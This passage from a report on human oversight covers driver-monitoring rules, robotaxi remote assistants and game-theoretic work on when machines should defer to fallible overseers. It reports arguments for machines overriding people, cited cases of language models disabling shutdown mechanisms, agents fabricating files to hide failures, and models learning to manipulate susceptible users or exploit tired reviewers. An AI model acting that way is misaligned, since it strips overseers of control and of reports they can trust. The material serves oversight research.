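The car uses a camera behind the steering wheel to detect distraction, according to the French government's information site Service-Public (2026). Internet Info Agency's *EU Mandates Driver Distraction Warning Systems in All New Cars from 2026* (2026) reports that the car gives an audible and visual alert when the driver's eyes have been off the road for more than 3.5 seconds. At 100 km/h, a car covers 97 metres in 3.5 seconds. The rules allow longer glances at low speeds. A driver who is looking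 ahead but thinking about something else gets no distraction warning.

The EU requirement may spread, as GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2026) lists a proposal for a UN regulation based on it. The Next Web's *Every new EU car now needs a camera that watches the driver* (2026) calls the cabin camera the most contentious part of the new EU rules.

A distraction warning leaves the driver in control. A car that drives itself but may need the driver to take over has to do more if the driver doesn't respond. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, sets out this sequence:

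1. The car looks for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking, deliberate head movements or use of the controls. If it hasn't found at least two such signs in the last 30 seconds, it warns the driver.
2. If the warning goes on for 15 seconds without a suitable response, the car asks the driver to take over.
3. If the driver still hasn't taken over after at least 10 more seconds, the car turns on its hazard lights, slows down and stops.

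A driver who falls asleep could therefore go 55 seconds or more before the car begins to slow, and at 60 km/h the car would travel more than 900 metres in that time. This is acceptable only because the car continues to drive itself until the person takes over. The sequence also reduces the risk of handing control to a sleeping driver, because a request alone doesn't transfer control. It protects less against a drowsy driver who wakes up, grabs the wheel and drives badly.

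The distraction warning has been required in every new EU car for only five months, so most cars on the road still lack it, and it is too early for Europe's crash statistics to show its full effect. A drop in the number of warnings would not prove that drivers are paying more attention, because they might just have learned to look up every three seconds. Frequent needless warnings could also cause drivers to develop alarm fatigue, as nurses do.

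### The people who assist robotaxis

Driverless taxis have no driver to alert, but they can request help from remote staff. In February and March 2026, seven companies described these staff in letters to US Senator Edward Markey. At most of the companies, the staff can't drive the vehicle. They answer its queries, approve its plans or suggest a path, and the vehicle's software determines whether and how to follow the advice.

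Tesla is an exception because its staff may drive a car at up to 10 mph as a last resort, though they take over only when it is stopped or nearly stopped. Waymo has a tool that lets staff prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but the company wrote that it had never used the tool outside training.

As of February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43 (Waymo, 2026). According to Waymo's letter, agents take requests from a shared pool rather than watching particular cars. They answer within seconds on average, and a car usually resolves its question before the answer arrives. This resembles the AI agents described earlier that withdraw a question once they have found the answer themselves.

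All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Without that rate, outsiders can't estimate the agents' workload or tell whether boredom or overload is the greater risk. If every Waymo vehicle were on the road and each sent one request an hour that took 30 seconds to handle, each agent would be busy for about 21 minutes an hour. At three requests per vehicle an hour, the agents would have more work than they could do.

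The letters give more detail about working hours. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, has the longest shifts of the four companies in the table.

| Company | Shift | Breaks | If someone is tired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 12 hours, day or night | Lunch and other breaks, away from the desk | Can report fatigue and take time off, with no retaliation |
| May Mobility | 7 hours 45 minutes | 10 minutes for every 75 worked, plus a 30-minute lunch | Stops work immediately, with no disciplinary action |
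| Tesla | Typically 7.5 hours of active work | Two of 15 minutes, plus a 30-minute lunch | Need not continue after reporting symptoms |
| Waymo | Typically 9 hours, including a 9 pm to 6 am shift | Agents can log out for a break | Gets no requests until they log back in |

Night shifts at Aurora and Waymo include the hours when the body clock promotes sleep most strongly, and breaks don't remove that sleepiness. May Mobility asks its staff before every shift whether they are well rested, and managers assess whether they are fit to work.

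These policies depend heavily on people admitting that they are tired. Tesla lets staff stop if they report fatigue, but it immediately removes anyone it finds drowsy and may dismiss them. That could encourage people to report fatigue early, or to hide it. Waymo immediately withdraws an agent's certification after a mistake and requires retraining. It measures correctness and handling time, so agents have a reason to answer quickly as well as correctly.

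Some of the companies' systems do respond to how attentive or busy the staff are. Tesla uses software to detect inattention, though it doesn't explain how. Zoox monitors how busy its centres are and can add staff, transfer requests to another centre or reduce the number of available robotaxis. Reducing the fleet is a form of adaptive automation because it limits incoming requests. Waymo sends each request only to an agent with the right certification, which accounts for lasting competence but not alertness. None of the seven letters describes a vehicle that gives less weight to an answer because the person is tired or has often been wrong.

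### A wrong answer about a school bus

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo vehicle in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2026) found that the car sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Six vehicles passed the bus in total, and none crashed.

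Senator Edward J. Markey's office used the case to question the companies' assurances that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. It asked whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines with local licences, but the NTSB said this one was in Novi, Michigan. Waymo's typical one-way delay is 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 for those abroad, while agents take seconds to respond. A slow connection would explain the mistake only if the delay was unusually long. Public information about the case doesn't establish whether the agent was tired, hurried or unable to see the signals clearly.

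A car can check a suggested path against its own sensors. In one example from Waymo's letter, a car delayed following a path because a cyclist was about to enter it. A wrong answer to a factual question is harder to reject, because the car asks when it is unsure of the fact. But it doesn't have to treat the answer as certain. Suppose a car is 90 percent sure that a bus's signals are active, and an agent who is right 95 percent of the time answers that they aren't. The car should still put the probability that the signals are active at 32 percent. With children nearby, that is enough reason to wait or ask someone else.

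The agent's mistake was one of a series of incidents. Waymo had recalled its vehicles in December 2025 after Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes of school buses since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). The remedy was a software update, which suggests that remote staff were only part of the problem. In November 2026, US regulators were investigating whether the update had worked, according to Chen's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026).

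## Whether to obey an overseer who makes mistakes

The Waymo car could have weighed the remote agent's wrong answer about the school bus against its own sensor data. But an overseer's order to stop is a veto, and a machine that weighed it the same way might decide to ignore it. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have studied when a machine would have reason to obey such an order, and how that changes when the person giving it is sometimes wrong.

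### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot whose only goal is to do what is best for a person, but which isn't sure what that is. The robot can act at once, perhaps disabling its off switch first, or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. The person knows how good the action is but can't write down in advance everything they want.

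Suppose the person never makes a mistake. If the action is good, they allow it, and the robot has lost nothing by waiting. If it is bad, they stop it and prevent the harm. Waiting is therefore never worse than the other two choices, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. With U as the action's value to the person,

gain from waiting = average of (chance that the person allows it × U) − max(average of U, 0)

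This is the value of information again, with the person's decision as the answer.

The result depends on the person's decision being linked to the value of the action. If lightning switched the robot off at random, the shutdown would carry no information, and the robot would do better to prevent it. The result also depends on the robot's uncertainty. A robot that is certain what the person wants has nothing to learn from them, so it has reason to wait only if they never make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore recommend building robots that are uncertain about their goals. But too much uncertainty makes a robot ineffective, and in their simulations this loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

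Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also considered people who do make mistakes. In their example, a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool alone, and it would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler an off switch. They modelled human error by assuming that the person allows an action with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−U / β))

where a larger β means more mistakes. If β is 5, the person allows 88 percent of actions worth 10 points, 55 percent of those worth 1 point and 12 percent of those worth −10. People in this model make most of their mistakes when little is at stake. That is a poor description of the testers in Anthropic's experiment, most of whom approved a clearly dangerous command.

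### The threshold for deferring

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allowed for any pattern of mistakes. In the simplest case, the overseer is right with the same probability q whether the action is good or bad. Suppose an action has an 80 percent chance of being good, worth 10 points, and otherwise loses 10. Acting without asking is worth 6 points on average. Deferring to the overseer is worth

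0.8 × q × 10 − 0.2 × (1 − q) × 10 = 10q − 2

so it is better than acting only if q is above 0.8. Because a good action gains as much as a bad one loses, the robot should simply follow whoever is more likely to be right, as in the basic rule of learning to defer.

Now suppose a bad action loses 100 points. Acting without asking is worth −12, so the robot's best alternative to deferring is to switch itself off, which is worth 0. Deferring is worth 28q − 20, which is better than 0 if q is above about 0.71.

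If the robot estimates in the morning that the overseer is right 90 percent of the time, it defers in both cases. If the estimate falls to 70 percent by the afternoon, deferring is worth 5 points in the first case and −0.4 in the second. The robot then acts alone in the first case, where the possible harm is small, and stops in the second, where it is large. The overseer loses the veto only in the first case, but the robot alone makes that decision.

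The threshold also depends on which mistakes the overseer makes. Under the general formula that Wängberg and colleagues derived, deferring is better than acting when

P(bad) × P(overseer stops a bad action) × harm > P(good) × P(overseer stops a good action) × benefit

The table applies this to the overseer from the earlier example, in the morning and in three possible afternoon states. For comparison, acting without asking is worth 6 points if a bad action loses 10 points, and −12 points if it loses 100.

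| Overseer | Bad actions stopped | Good actions stopped | Value of deferring if a bad action loses 10 | Value of deferring if it loses 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 84% | 16% | 6.4 | 3.5 |
| Afternoon, stricter criterion | 69% | 7% | 6.8 | 1.2 |
| Afternoon, half the sensitivity | 69% | 31% | 4.9 | −0.7 |
| Afternoon, lapses | 69% | 13% | 6.3 | 0.8 |
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 6.0 | −12.0 |

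The three afternoon overseers miss the same number of bad actions, but the robot should defer to only two of them. When the possible harm is small, the overseer with the stricter criterion for stopping an action is even more useful than in the morning, because they stop fewer good actions, which are four times as common as bad ones. The fall in detections to 69 percent is therefore not enough information for the robot to choose correctly.

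If an overseer approves every request, a system that asks for approval is no safer than one that acts alone, though its actions look supervised.

Robots don't always defer more to a more reliable overseer. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) extended the game to two robots. When the robots were unsure whether their interests conflicted, under some conditions one of them deferred more as the overseer became less reliable. In a version with one robot defending against an adversary, asking an overseer who chose at random was never better than acting alone.

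### When the overseer can't see what the machine sees

In the original game, the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that without this assumption, the best policy can bypass even a person who reasons perfectly. In the paper's example, an assistant has code for deleting someone's files. The code works on either the old or the new version of the operating system, and only the assistant knows which. Only the person knows which version their computer runs. Each possibility is equally likely.

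| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old version | 3 | −5 |
| Computer runs the new version | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks but doesn't say which code it has, the person should refuse if they have the old version and agree if they have the new one, which earns 1 point on average. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. If it could tell the person which code it had, always asking would average 2. Garber and colleagues proved that an assistant can always defer without lowering the average score if it can pass on everything it observes. But limited communication can lead it to defer less than if it couldn't communicate at all.

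An overseer can also make the wrong decision because they don't know why the machine is asking. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a warehouse robot that detects a failing shelf bracket, which the operator can't see. Taking an item quickly from that shelf is worth 430 points if the bracket is sound and −840 if it isn't. The operator puts the chance of a hazard at 30 percent, so they would expect the action to gain 49 points on average and would approve it. Asking loses 100 points and wouldn't change the decision, so the robot doesn't ask, and the shelf's load falls into the aisle.

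The operator here is neither tired nor careless. If the robot and the operator shared a convention that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, a request would be reason enough to stop, and the loss would be 100 points instead of 840. Requests from an agent that asks before every command can't indicate a hazard in this way.

An overseer who knows much less than the machine can still be useful if their decisions reliably avoid danger. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) studies a repeated game in which an agent chooses at each step whether to act or ask, while the overseer chooses whether to trust it or step in. In one simulation, the agent's original route crossed lava. The overseer didn't know where the agent was going and, when stepping in, picked at random among moves that avoided the lava. The two learned together when to ask and when to step in, and the agent reached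 its goal without touching the lava.

Overman and Bayati also proved that the agent can't benefit from acting more independently in a way that harms the person, provided the two sides' rewards fit together in certain ways. The designer has to make sure they do. The overseer can't intervene unless the agent asks, so the agent's willingness to ask is the only safeguard.

### The case for overriding people

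The argument for disobedience is that an order is only evidence of what a person wants, and sometimes poor evidence. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that infers the person's preferences from all the orders so far, then does what best satisfies those preferences.

Suppose a thermostat has two settings, and a person always wants the same one but presses the wrong button 30 percent of the time. A thermostat that obeys every press is right 70 percent of the time. One that follows the majority of the first five presses has an 84 percent chance of being right, because the correct presses usually outnumber the mistakes.

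Milli and colleagues proved that with a correct model of the person, the best robot of this kind never does worse on average than an obedient one, and does better unless the person is perfectly rational. It eventually gains most with people who make many mistakes, though it takes longer to learn from them. An obedient robot can't do better than its orders, so requiring obedience means giving up this gain. On this view, a robot can disobey a person and still serve them. Milli and colleagues say that a self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in snow, but shouldn't let a child switch it to manual driving by accident.

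The result can reverse if the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose the person never presses the wrong button but wants a cooler room on the 30 percent of days when they exercise, and the thermostat has no record of exercise. If it follows the majority of the person's requests, it will override every request for a cooler room. It will then be right 70 percent of the time, whereas obeying would have been right every time. Because its model leaves out exercise, it will also underestimate the person's reliability, at 70 percent.

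The simulations by Milli and colleagues followed the same pattern. Robots whose models of what people want lacked some relevant features were less obedient than they should have been, and could do worse than robots that obeyed every order. Robots whose models had extra, irrelevant features were more obedient than necessary but still did better than robots that obeyed every order. An overly complex model is therefore safer than an overly simple one.

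Milli and colleagues also tested a safeguard. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether it would have chosen to obey each one had it come first. With the inference method they used, the answer should almost always be yes. If it often isn't, the robot's model is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. The safeguard improved results for robots whose models were missing features and did no harm to the others. The inference method also chose the same actions when the robot misjudged how error-prone the person was, whereas the theoretically best method did not. Milli and colleagues concluded that robots should eventually decide for themselves which orders to follow, but should err on the side of obedience until their models are better.

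A robot can also mistake indecision for error. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, point out that there are some options a person cannot rank. Someone forced to choose between them may choose differently each time and so look irrational to the robot. Letting the person answer "I can't compare these" would avoid this. Benavoli and colleagues also criticise the model that Wängberg and colleagues used, because it treats a person who makes a mistake as if they were trying to get the worst result.

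### The case for deference regardless

The results in favour of selective obedience assume that the robot's beliefs are sound. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that people need an off switch mainly for cases where those beliefs are wrong. In Carey's example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 point or a risky one that is equally likely to gain 2 or lose 50. One robot in ten has a programming error that reverses a sign, so it values the 50-point loss at +54 and takes the risky action whatever the person says. The 50-point loss therefore happens in 5 percent of cases and lowers the average by 2.5 points, more than all the other cases can make up.

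Adding a shutdown command doesn't help if the robot decides whether to follow it, because the faulty robot expects a large gain from carrying on. If the designers hard-code the robot to obey, the person can order the safe action and shut down any robot that starts on the risky one. Nine robots in ten then earn 1 point and the tenth earns 0, for an average of 0.9. Shutdown now depends on one small component that engineers can verify, instead of on the robot's whole model of what people want. It still fails if the robot can find a way around that component.

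The same argument applies to the robot that acted alone because its overseer was right only 70 percent of the time. The robot was 80 percent confident in its action, so acting was worth 6 points and deferring was worth 5. If the robot is overconfident and only 30 percent of such actions are good, acting is worth −4 and deferring is worth 0. Deferring scores 1 point less than acting when the robot's confidence is justified and 4 points more when it isn't, so deferring is the better policy if the robot is overconfident in this way more than one time in five.

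A supporter of overriding could reply that a robot that knew how often it was overconfident would lower its confidence and then defer under the ordinary threshold. Carey answers that the robot would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and no practical program can reason over so many possibilities. The disagreement is largely about how well a machine can estimate its own error rate. Benavoli and colleagues take a middle position, proving that if the person makes mistakes, a robot will stay under supervision only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about what the person wants. Standard neural networks don't do this when they give a single prediction.

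Other researchers remove the calculation altogether. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives a machine five objectives in order of priority: deferring to the person, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and, last, doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can outweigh a failure to defer. For example, if task results range from −10 to 10, acting without permission can gain at most 20 points, so a bonus of more than 20 for waiting means that waiting always scores higher, ignoring the three objectives in between. Benavoli and colleagues similarly give a shutdown instruction absolute priority over the task. They cite experiments in which several language models from 2025 sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish their work.

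A machine built to Nayebi's design waits no matter how unreliable its overseer is. In the worked example, deferring to an overseer who is right 70 percent of the time gives up only 1 point when a bad action loses 10 points, and 0.4 when a bad action loses 100. If the overseer chooses at random, deferring gives up 3 and 6 points respectively.

### Obedience needs a vigilant person

Obedience alone doesn't guarantee a good result. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, proved that a machine will benefit the person, or at least do no harm on average, if three conditions hold:

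- Obedience: the machine always shuts down when the person tells it to.
- Vigilance: the person tells it to shut down whenever, on the information they have, that would be better than letting it continue.
- Caution: shutting it down does no harm on average. Without this condition, the machine could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

A nervous overseer who stops too many actions still counts as vigilant, but one who approves them by reflex does not. Nayebi proved that a fully obedient machine can be harmful on average, and needed the same assumption of vigilance to rule this out. That assumption allows no lapses, but people in the vigilance experiments missed some targets even when they were fresh.

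Carey and Everitt make the machine responsible for keeping the person vigilant. If a machine following this principle estimated that its overseer was becoming less reliable, it would help them rather than discount their orders. Carey and Everitt suggest that the machine could explain the consequences of its plans in detail, or that other AI systems could debate a plan in front of the person. They also suggest favouring small or reversible actions, which limits the damage if the person still misses something.

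### Authority without accuracy

Another argument for deference doesn't depend on who is more often right. A train driver must stop at a red signal even if it is probably faulty, because the driver doesn't have the authority to overrule it. An overseer's authority over a machine could rest on a similar rule, so the overseer would not lose it by giving one wrong order or getting tired.

Carey and Everitt formalize what a person loses without this authority. They imagine a chatbot that manipulates its user into giving the wrong instruction, works out what the user really wants, and then does the opposite of what they said. It shuts down exactly when it should, but it would fail the user if their wishes changed and they simply wanted it to do as they said. Carey and Everitt proved that to leave room for such changes of mind, a machine must obey the person and keep them vigilant, even if it correctly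 guesses what they want.

It is less clear why a machine much more capable than its overseers would accept their authority. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) suggests that such a machine might conclude for itself that human trust and legitimate institutions are worth preserving, but leaves open whether this differs from having the right values. It warns that even successful human arrangements of this kind, such as the limits on Roman dictators, have tended to weaken over time.

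*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate overseers, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction, including a malicious one. Supporters of deference can use this distinction to answer the toddler example. The car can ignore the toddler because nobody made the toddler an overseer, so it doesn't need to keep rating the child's judgement. If an adult overseer becomes too tired to continue, their employer can replace them, but the machine can't dismiss them by lowering its estimate of their reliability.

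A machine that accepts every order to stop doesn't have to act on every approval. Suppose an overseer who is right 70 percent of the time approves the action that could lose 100 points. The approval raises the chance that the action is good from 80 to 90 percent, but the action is still worth about −0.6 points on average, so the machine should wait or ask someone else. Taking the overseer's reliability into account makes the machine more careful here, but it would make the machine less careful if used to discount an order to stop.

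This asymmetry works only if stopping is safe. Carey and Everitt note that switching off a system that runs an electricity network could be dangerous, and that a system may have handed work to other programs that keep running after it is switched off. They argue that shutdown should mean ending the system's influence and returning control responsibly. For a car on a fast road, that could mean slowing down with its hazard lights on, as the rules for automated lane keeping require.

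## How modelling overseers can weaken oversight

A machine that obeys every order to stop can still weaken oversight, because its estimate of a person's reliability, fatigue and attention may determine which decisions reach that person. The estimate can also affect what the machine learns from the person's approvals and how much practice the person gets.

### Bypassing an overseer who is right

Mou and colleagues, whose deferral system tracks an expert's recent mistakes, warn that the system takes over more cases when its estimate of the expert falls. If the system is the one in error, this removes the person who might have noticed. In their simulations, the system deferred fewer images when a simulated expert's accuracy dropped, most visibly when the drop was sharp. They did not simulate a classifier that goes wrong partway through, so the harm they warn of is untested.

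Suppose a classifier is right on 85 percent of scans, and a radiologist is right on 95 percent in the morning and 75 percent in the afternoon. The hospital buys a new scanner, and the classifier's accuracy on the new images falls to 60 percent, but its confidence stays the same. In the morning the system defers to the radiologist, so the problem does no harm and may go unnoticed. In the afternoon it classifies every scan itself and gets 60 percent right, when the tired radiologist would have got 75 percent right.

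A system's own mistakes can make it underestimate its overseer. Suppose it can check the overseer's answers only against its own, which it treats as 95 percent reliable. It starts with an 80 percent probability that the overseer is alert, and its model has alert people answering correctly 90 percent of the time and tired people 60 percent. If the overseer disagrees with it on three yes-or-no questions in a row, the probability that the overseer is alert falls to 14 percent. But if a software fault made the system wrong all three times, the overseer was right all three times. A system that defers only to people above some threshold of reliability could then stop deferring when it most needs correction.

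Checking against official answers reduces this problem but does not remove it. In another test, Mou and colleagues used 24,783 tweets that people had labelled as hate speech, merely offensive or neither. They note that the labels contain known biases, which a deferral system may inherit. The system would count a moderator who disagreed with a biased label as wrong and send that moderator fewer cases.

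Mou and colleagues say that experts should remain able to override the system, but this helps only if the experts see the cases the system has kept rather than passed to them.

### Learning from tired approvals

When an overseer approves an agent's plan, that approval can also become training data. Developers commonly train language models on human ratings, and they often judge deployed agents by how many tasks the agents complete and how often users disapprove. Mitchell and colleagues describe how this could create a feedback loop. A tired overseer may quickly approve a plan because its explanation is fluent, when an alert one might have examined the plan and withheld approval. If training counts every approval as a success, it can reward confident summaries, fewer interruptions and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim. These encourage the next overseer to look less closely, and that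 person's approvals then feed into the next round of training.

This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever developers measure approval but want correct actions that someone has properly examined. Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a possibility and have not tested it.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, explain why collecting more ratings might not help. Developers often train a reward model, which learns to score answers from people's choices between pairs of them. The usual formula is

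P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

If raters' preferences depend on their state, the reward model learns from the average over all the states they were in. For example, rested people might prefer a careful plan to a smooth but superficial one 70 percent of the time, and tired people only 40 percent.

| Ratings from tired people | Ratings that favour the careful plan | Careful plan's learned score minus the smooth plan's |
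|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 0.85 |
| 20% | 64% | 0.58 |
| 60% | 52% | 0.08 |
| 80% | 46% | −0.16 |

When more than two-thirds of the ratings come from tired people, the smooth plan scores higher. Collecting a million more ratings in the same proportions would only make that result more precise. Checking whether raters agree may not reveal the problem, because working under the same conditions may shift all their ratings in the same direction.

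Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk focus mainly on prolonged stress, though the same calculation applies to fatigue. They propose a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but do not measure the effect. Most public evidence of strain among these workers is about content moderators rather than people who rank answers. The data available to researchers also usually omit how long raters had been working and when they took breaks.

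Turan proposes a system that would record which actions a reviewer always approves or always blocks, and use that record to adjust its thresholds for asking for approval. Like the program that learned to predict people's data-sharing choices, this system would copy a careless reviewer's mistakes. Turan would re-evaluate any new rules before using them, which could catch those mistakes if the evaluation doesn't rely on the same approvals.

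Mitchell and colleagues argue that human preferences are an unreliable guide to the quality of oversight, because users often prefer fluent, agreeable answers that make them less sceptical. They therefore disagree with people who expect training on those preferences to align systems well enough to make vigilant oversight unnecessary. They accept preference training as one part of an oversight system if developers audit approvals against an independent measure of how well people are reviewing. A model of the overseer could help by letting developers give less weight to approvals from people who were probably exhausted.

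### Experiments on susceptible users

In several experiments, models treated simulated users or customers differently if they were susceptible. These results are only indirect evidence of how models would treat overseers who approve an agent's actions.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known early experiment, described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained small language models of that time on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about temptations such as drug use or theft. Some users gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged the harmful behaviour, and their background descriptions suggested they were gullible or depended on the chatbot. Even when only 2 percent of users were like this, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate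 advice. The result also held when the descriptions did not call these users gullible.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the change when only 2 percent of users were susceptible. Mixing safety examples into the training data had little effect, even when they made up 75 percent of it. Filtering out conversations that another model considered harmful worked better in some settings. But in a flight-booking task, the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, and the model learned to talk people out of booking instead.

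The trained therapist model's written reasoning almost always justified its behaviour as good for the user. Such reasoning may not reflect what produced the answer. Still, developers should be wary if a system takes decisions away from tired overseers and similarly explains that it is sparing them.

Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid rater who will score its answer. It can therefore learn what works on raters in general, but not on a particular one. An approval system that gave the agent an estimate of its overseer's alertness would remove this protection. Even without such information, training can encourage deception. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead evaluators about factual and coding questions.

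*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) studies a model trained to satisfy a mix of different kinds of user. It examines whether training makes the model endorse users more readily in general (a change in criterion) or makes it worse at telling users who are at fault from those who aren't (a loss of sensitivity). The model became more lenient with all users. The paper also cites theoretical work showing that when a user's type is hidden, preference learning optimises for an average over the types. Hiding an overseer's state from an agent may therefore prevent it from targeting tired overseers, but the agent could still learn a style that gets past them and use it with everyone.

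A model can also become less reliable with vulnerable people even if nobody has rewarded it for exploiting them. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that five models made more errors after fine-tuning for warmth. The problem was worst when users disclosed feelings such as sadness. Emotional messages raised errors by about 19 percent more than warmth training alone would predict.

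Instructions can produce targeting without further training. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested 15 models as customer-service assistants. They first found which of two options each model recommended, such as a $420 refund over a $150 voucher, and then told it to promote the other. They also varied one sentence in the customer's message, so that the customer said either "Money is extremely tight for me right now" or that money was not an issue.

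Fourteen of the models promoted the option they were told to promote, and 12 used the customer's distress or money trouble as a reason to choose it. Among the nine open models, the instruction increased such exploitation by 6.7 percentage points more for anxious customers than for calm ones, and by 10.4 points more for customers short of money than for those who weren't. The models used a customer's lack of knowledge slightly less often than a customer's claim to be knowledgeable, and whether a customer had anyone to talk to made no clear difference. GPT-6.1-sol, the one model that did not follow the instruction, promoted the option in at most 2.1 percent of replies.

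These were written scenarios, and no customer mentioned being tired. They show that current models can use a disclosed weakness to serve a goal, but not that an agent seeking approval would do the same to an exhausted overseer.

### When the estimate reveals weak scrutiny

A system can use the same estimate to decide when to spare its overseer and to predict when the overseer is least likely to notice a problem. Mitchell and colleagues argue that an agent that could predict what a person won't inspect could keep harmful behaviour out of view. They cite experiments in which agents concealed their failures, for instance by fabricating files, but the further step of exploiting a particular person's inattention remains an argument rather than an experimental finding. Outside attackers could also exploit reviewers' limits by flooding them with requests.

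*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), which favours personalised AI, concedes that a model of someone's biases and emotional vulnerabilities could also help a system manipulate that person. Over time, the system might shift the person's preferences in ways that suit somebody else.

*Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a paper about robots, suggests that influence may be acceptable rather than harmful if it serves the person's own goals, is transparent and leaves room for informed refusal. An agent would meet this standard if it held a question until after the overseer's break and showed that it had done so, but not if it timed the same question to make approval more likely. An observer who saw only the time of the request might be unable to tell which the agent had done.

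### Losing practice

As automation improves, people intervene less often and so are less prepared when they have to. Bainbridge (1983) called this loss of practice an irony of automation.

A model of the overseer can add to this effect. Suppose a classifier is right 85 percent of the time, and an expert is right 88 percent of the time while in regular practice but 80 percent after six months without cases. A run of bad luck lowers the system's estimate of the expert to 84 percent, so it stops deferring. The estimate is wrong at first, but six months later the expert really is worse than the classifier. Exploratory referrals could reveal the mistake if they started soon enough, but if they started after six months, they would seem to confirm that the system had been right to stop deferring.

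Mitchell and colleagues review studies that link extended use of AI to loss of skill, weaker critical thinking and reduced vigilance. Some of this evidence is only loosely related to oversight. For example, they cite initial evidence that people who used language models to write essays had reduced brain connectivity, but this doesn't show whether those people would catch an agent's mistake.

More relevant research found that experienced software developers who oversaw coding agents treated an agent's plan as an accurate account of what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also became "cognitively distant" from the code they had to review, and found even simple problems hard to locate. This shows that people use shortcuts while working with agents, but to show that they lose skill, a study would have to test the same people without an agent before and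 after months of using one. Jarmak adds that researchers have rarely tested whether findings about people who review an AI's suggestions also hold for people who review its autonomous actions.

Beginners may never acquire the skill in the first place. Someone who has always worked through an agent may not know enough about the task to take over when the agent fails.

Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that these effects are modest and that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user is supposed to authorise, often while a long plan is already under way. They also argue that agents are changing too quickly for people to adjust. These are reasons to expect that people will find it harder to adapt, but they don't show that people won't. Part of the evidence is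 people's own reports that they struggle to stay engaged, which can't establish whether the difficulty will last.

### Responsibility for a doubtful approval

If a system requests approval from someone it has already rated as too tired to judge, the record will still show that a person approved. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a legal design for controlling agents in which each approval is recorded under a named person, so that reflexive approvals can be traced to whoever gave them. The paper acknowledges that the design does not cover how well that person evaluates the request.

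Attributing approvals to individual reviewers may discourage careless clicking, but it can also lead to unfair blame. Suppose a system estimates late in the afternoon that a reviewer would catch only 30 percent of dangerous actions. It sends her a request anyway and records her approval, and the action destroys a customer's data. The records now show that her employer relied on a check that would probably fail. The reviewer may never have seen the estimate and may have had no authority to stop work. Holding her solely responsible would be unfair, though courts might still do so.

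If a rule treats fatigue estimates as evidence against an employer, the employer might decide not to measure fatigue at all, since nobody could then prove that it knew its overseers were tired. Any such rule would therefore need to come with a duty to check whether oversight works.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends deciding in advance who is accountable. Responsibility can be assigned to roles, such as the system's owner or the authority that approves its use, so that it doesn't depend entirely on finding one person who made the decisive choice. Whoever allowed the system to rely on exhausted reviewers would then share responsibility for the result.

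Mitchell and colleagues think that users currently bear almost all of the burden of oversight, since they have to pursue their own goals with an agent while also judging whether each step is safe. They recommend giving oversight to people who have the expertise for it and do not benefit from approving the output, and removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. Jarmak observes that even a well-meaning reviewer may reasonably skim when the consequences of a missed defect seem remote.

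### What Article 14 requires

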